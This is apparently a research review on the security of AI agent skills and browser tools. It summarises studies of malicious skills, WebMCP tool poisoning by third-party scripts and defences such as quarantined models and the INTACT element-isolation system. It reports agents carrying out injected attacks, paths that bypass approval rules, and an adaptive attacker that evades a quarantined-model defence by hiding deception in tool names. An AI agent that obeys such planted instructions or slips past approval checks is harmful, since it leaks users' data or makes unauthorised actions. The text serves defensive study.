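*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) measured how agents behaved with a malicious skill already installed. The test had 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. Ten of the malicious tasks used real skills from ClawHub, and the rest used popular skills to which the researchers had added an attack. In each malicious task, the user asked for something ordinary, such as editing a document, and the attack was part of the skill's normal procedure. The researchers ran every task in a controlled environment with fake credentials and recorded what the agent did.

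They tested some models twice, once with a basic set of tools and once inside a commercial coding agent:

| Model | Set-up | Attack succeeded (of 91) | Agent blocked or refused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Basic tools | 75 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Basic tools | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 64 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Basic tools | 27 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Basic tools | 17 | 30 |
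| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 |

In the remaining tasks, the agent never reached the attack or the outcome was unclear. For example, GPT-5.4-mini with basic tools avoided more than half of the attacks but refused none.

Sonnet blocked 56 attacks in Claude Code, up from 30 with basic tools, which Zhuang and colleagues describe as a more active defence, but the number of successful attacks also nearly doubled. Among the tasks in which Sonnet either carried out or blocked the attack, it carried out 17 of 47 (36%) with basic tools and 33 of 89 (37%) in Claude Code. Haiku's rate was 96% in both set-ups. This comparison is rough because the tasks that agents reached may have differed in difficulty, but it suggests that the coding agents mainly helped the models get far enough into a skill to encounter the attack, and did little to change how they responded.

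Agents were best at resisting hidden messages and obvious attempts to override their instructions. They did worst when the attack looked like routine set-up, such as changing a configuration file or connecting a new service. Most malicious skills on ClawHub used a similar disguise, with instructions for users to install a fake prerequisite.

Scanning the skills first would have stopped some of these attacks. The best existing scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious tasks, while VirusTotal flagged none. The researchers' own scanner, which used a language model, flagged 80 and wrongly flagged two of the 50 harmless tasks. It may do less well on attacks that other people design.

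More capable models have replaced most of those in the study. The researchers also chose the attacks to cover many kinds of harm rather than to match what people encounter in marketplaces, so the 33 successes out of 91 don't measure how likely a typical skill is to harm a Claude Code user.

### What text from real skills can reach

An honest skill also influences what an agent does with its permissions. In September 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, examined how text from a skill travels through 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw. Their method had three steps:

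1. They searched each agent's source code for paths by which a skill's text could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file.
2. They generated test skills for these paths, put a unique marker in each, and ran them in the agents.
3. If the marker arrived in the operation, they checked for a harmful effect, such as the disclosure of a planted file.

This exposed 104 vulnerabilities. In 49 of them, the skill's author could choose a command for the agent to run, and most of the others let the author read or change files. All the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, so a different model might have followed fewer of the instructions.

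The main tests used permissive settings, with nobody to approve actions. The researchers then repeated the attacks under the strictest approval settings that worked without a person present. Of the 89 vulnerabilities these settings applied to, 31 (35%) could still be exploited. Some agents could reach the operation by a path that bypassed the approval rules, and in other cases the rules didn't cover the operation.

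The researchers also pasted the text of each skill into an ordinary user message. Only 33 of the 104 attacks worked this way, and the researchers attribute the difference partly to agents' standing instructions to follow installed skills. The true gap is probably smaller, because the 104 included only attacks that had already worked as skills. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second attempt even as skills.

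Wang and colleagues ran 633 real skills from marketplaces and official collections. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%), text from the skill reached a sensitive operation along one of the vulnerable paths. This figure measures exposure, whether or not the skill was malicious. For example, a skill for drawing charts might specify a file name for the finished picture. If the agent saves the picture under that name, the skill's text has reached an operation that writes files, even though the user got what they wanted. By comparison, researchers who checked suspicious skills by hand had confirmed between 0.1% and 0.3% of the skills they scanned as malicious.

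The exposure still matters because small edits turned 15 of these real skills into complete attacks. If an intruder took over such a skill, the agent would already be using its text where the attack requires it.

### Separating reading from acting

Because models can fail, Google (2026) advises people who build browser agents not to rely on safety measures inside the model. It recommends fixed rules, such as limiting which websites an agent can contact during a task. It also suggests a critic, a second model that compares each planned tool call with the user's request. The critic usually doesn't see the untrusted text, so that text can't persuade it. But without that text, the critic may be unable to tell whether an address the agent copied from a web page is the right one.

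Other designs use two models. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, while a privileged model has the tools and receives only limited information from the first. An instruction hidden in the text may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't act on it, for example by sending an email. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) object in *WebMCP-Phalanx* that such designs assume the system already knows which text is untrusted.

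A browser's normal records often don't show which parts of a web page third-party scripts created or changed. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) tracked which scripts had created or changed each element, such as a link, button or paragraph, on 1,270 real pages. The browser's normal records attributed 58.7% of the third-party elements to the site itself, because third-party scripts had written or altered them inside the site's own page.

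Iqbal's system, INTACT, uses this more complete record and shows the model one element at a time. The model also receives the user's request and a log of the steps so far, but no text from other elements. It decides whether to click, type or select something in that element. A program outside the model then carries out the step only if the element allows it, and asks the user before acting on third-party content. If a note on an insurance site contains an instruction to open a different insurer's quote, the model sees the note by itself, and nothing happens because a note can't be clicked.

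Iqbal tested the worst case by telling the model to obey any malicious instructions it found and inserting one attack into each of 1,091 real pages. When the model planned from the whole page at once, 73.1% of the attacks succeeded. With INTACT, 12.8% of them led the model to propose a step, and each of those steps would still have needed the user's consent.

INTACT made 55 model calls for a typical task instead of one, and took 83 seconds instead of 2.5, though running the calls in parallel could remove much of the delay. Iqbal estimates that isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks, but a model that judged the plans rated 10% of INTACT's as inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary ones. The design also works badly for some tasks. For instance, a model that receives one price at a time can't pick the cheapest of three flights.

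### WebMCP and third-party scripts

WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a page offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser, so it belongs to the history of both third-party scripts and agent tools. An online shop could register a checkout tool, and the agent would call it with an address and a payment method instead of working out which buttons to click. Google (2026) has offered WebMCP since Chrome 149 as an origin trial, in which websites sign up to test an experimental feature with their visitors.

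By default, Chrome lets only the page and frames from the same origin register tools. A frame from another origin can register them only if the site's owner adds a permission to the frame. Most ads load in such frames, so they normally can't offer the agent a tool. Other sites and frames can't see or use the page's tools unless the page names their origins, as Google (2026) explains in its security advice for site owners.

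These limits don't stop a script that the page loads directly. The script tag has long let third-party code run with the page's own origin, so the visitor counter on the shop's checkout page can register WebMCP tools alongside the shop's own.

A malicious visitor-counter script could already read whatever customers typed into the page, so an attacker might not need a tool to steal card numbers. But the agent may have information that was never on the page, such as sales figures from another service or details from earlier in the conversation. The script can't read the agent's context directly, but it can offer a tool that takes that information as an input.

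### Replaced and misleading tools

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) tested what such a script could do. Agents using GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given four tasks, including emailing a sales report and completing a purchase. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server.

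| What the script did | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Registered a tool's name before the site could | 100% | 17% |
| Removed the site's tool and put another in its place | 94% | 18% |
| Added a tool with a misleading description | 59% | 81% |
| Combined a false name or replacement with a misleading description | 61% | 85% |
| Buried the misleading instruction in a very long description | 36% | 85% |

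A better model offers little protection against a replaced tool, because the model is shown only a tool with the expected name. Misleading descriptions worked somewhat less often on newer models than on older ones, and the very long description never worked on Opus. But those attacks left most tasks intact, so a user would have had less reason to suspect them. The replaced tools disrupted most tasks because of how the researchers had written them, and a more careful attacker could write one that returns a normal-looking result.

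In a separate test, a script succeeded in replacing a tool every time it acted before the agent started, but never after the agent had fetched its list of tools.

The researchers then tried two simple defences. They tied each tool's name to the origin that had registered it and restricted what information third-party tools could receive. The agents still called the malicious tools in most attempts, but successful thefts fell to zero.

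These defences would be harder to apply on a real page. In the experiment, the researchers' own software simulated the origin rules. In a browser, the shop's script and the visitor counter share one origin, so a rule based on origin would treat both scripts' tools the same way. The agents also ran outside a browser and used a substitute for Chrome's version of WebMCP, so success rates in Chrome may differ.

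### Giving tools an owner

A system Lee and colleagues proposed in August addresses part of this problem. When a script registers a tool, the system gives the script a secret credential, and only a script with that credential can replace or remove the tool. Attacks that overwrote or removed the site's tools succeeded in all 20 attempts without the defence and in none with it.

Presenting the credential proves only that a script has it, not which script it is or whether the site trusts it. A malicious script gets a valid credential for its own tool just as the shop does, and it can still claim a name by registering first. The researchers conclude that the browser needs to record which script registered each tool and the site needs to declare which scripts it trusts, much as it does in a Content Security Policy (CSP). Even if browsers supported such a declaration, many sites might leave it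 out, since most still send no CSP.

To guard against misleading text, the system adds a quarantined model that reads tool descriptions and results before the privileged model can use them. Misleading descriptions succeeded in 69 of 80 attempts without a defence and in none with the quarantined model. Successful attacks through tool results fell from 42 of 80 to two. The agent completed 56 of 80 tasks under attack and 61 without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

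The defence did much worse against an attacker who adapted. Lee and colleagues gave a simulated attacker the quarantined model's instructions and let it see which attempts worked. The attacker got past the defence with 15 of 16 attacks, usually after one rewrite, by moving the deception from the tool's description to its name. The agent then called the tool because the name suited the task. The researchers suggest delaying every call until the system has checked all the text about a tool, including its name.

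Their experiments also showed that text from a page's script can stay in the agent's context after the agent leaves the page and the script stops running, a problem that ordinary scripts don't have. In one test, a tool on the first page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. The attack succeeded in 80% of runs. Removing the tool when the agent left the page reduced the success rate only to 70%, but also marking the tool's old results as no longer trusted reduced it to zero.

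### Whether permissions reveal bad tools

The evidence so far supports the sixth prediction, that coarse permissions would not separate good tools from bad ones. Tan and colleagues found descriptions or code for 1,127 tools from popular MCP projects, and 886 of them (79%) declared at least one sensitive ability, such as using the network or opening files. A warning about every such tool would give users very little information, much as cookie access revealed little about the 100 popular web scripts. The malicious email server postmark-mcp needed permission to send email, just as a legitimate version would have.

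The fake prerequisites on ClawHub are the best counterexample. A skill for office software shouldn't need to download an unknown program, so a rule against this would have stopped many attacks with little disruption to legitimate skills. But that rule is more specific than permission to run commands, which many legitimate skills need to install ordinary packages. Nobody seems to have compared the permissions of malicious and legitimate tools of the same kind on a large scale, which would test the prediction directly.

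Coarse permissions can still usefully remove abilities that a tool doesn't need. Many servers could probably run without file access, since only 204 of the 1,127 tools declared it. But declarations aren't a safe basis for setting those limits. When Tan and colleagues ran 33 of the servers, four showed network activity that the researchers had not expected from the tools' descriptions.
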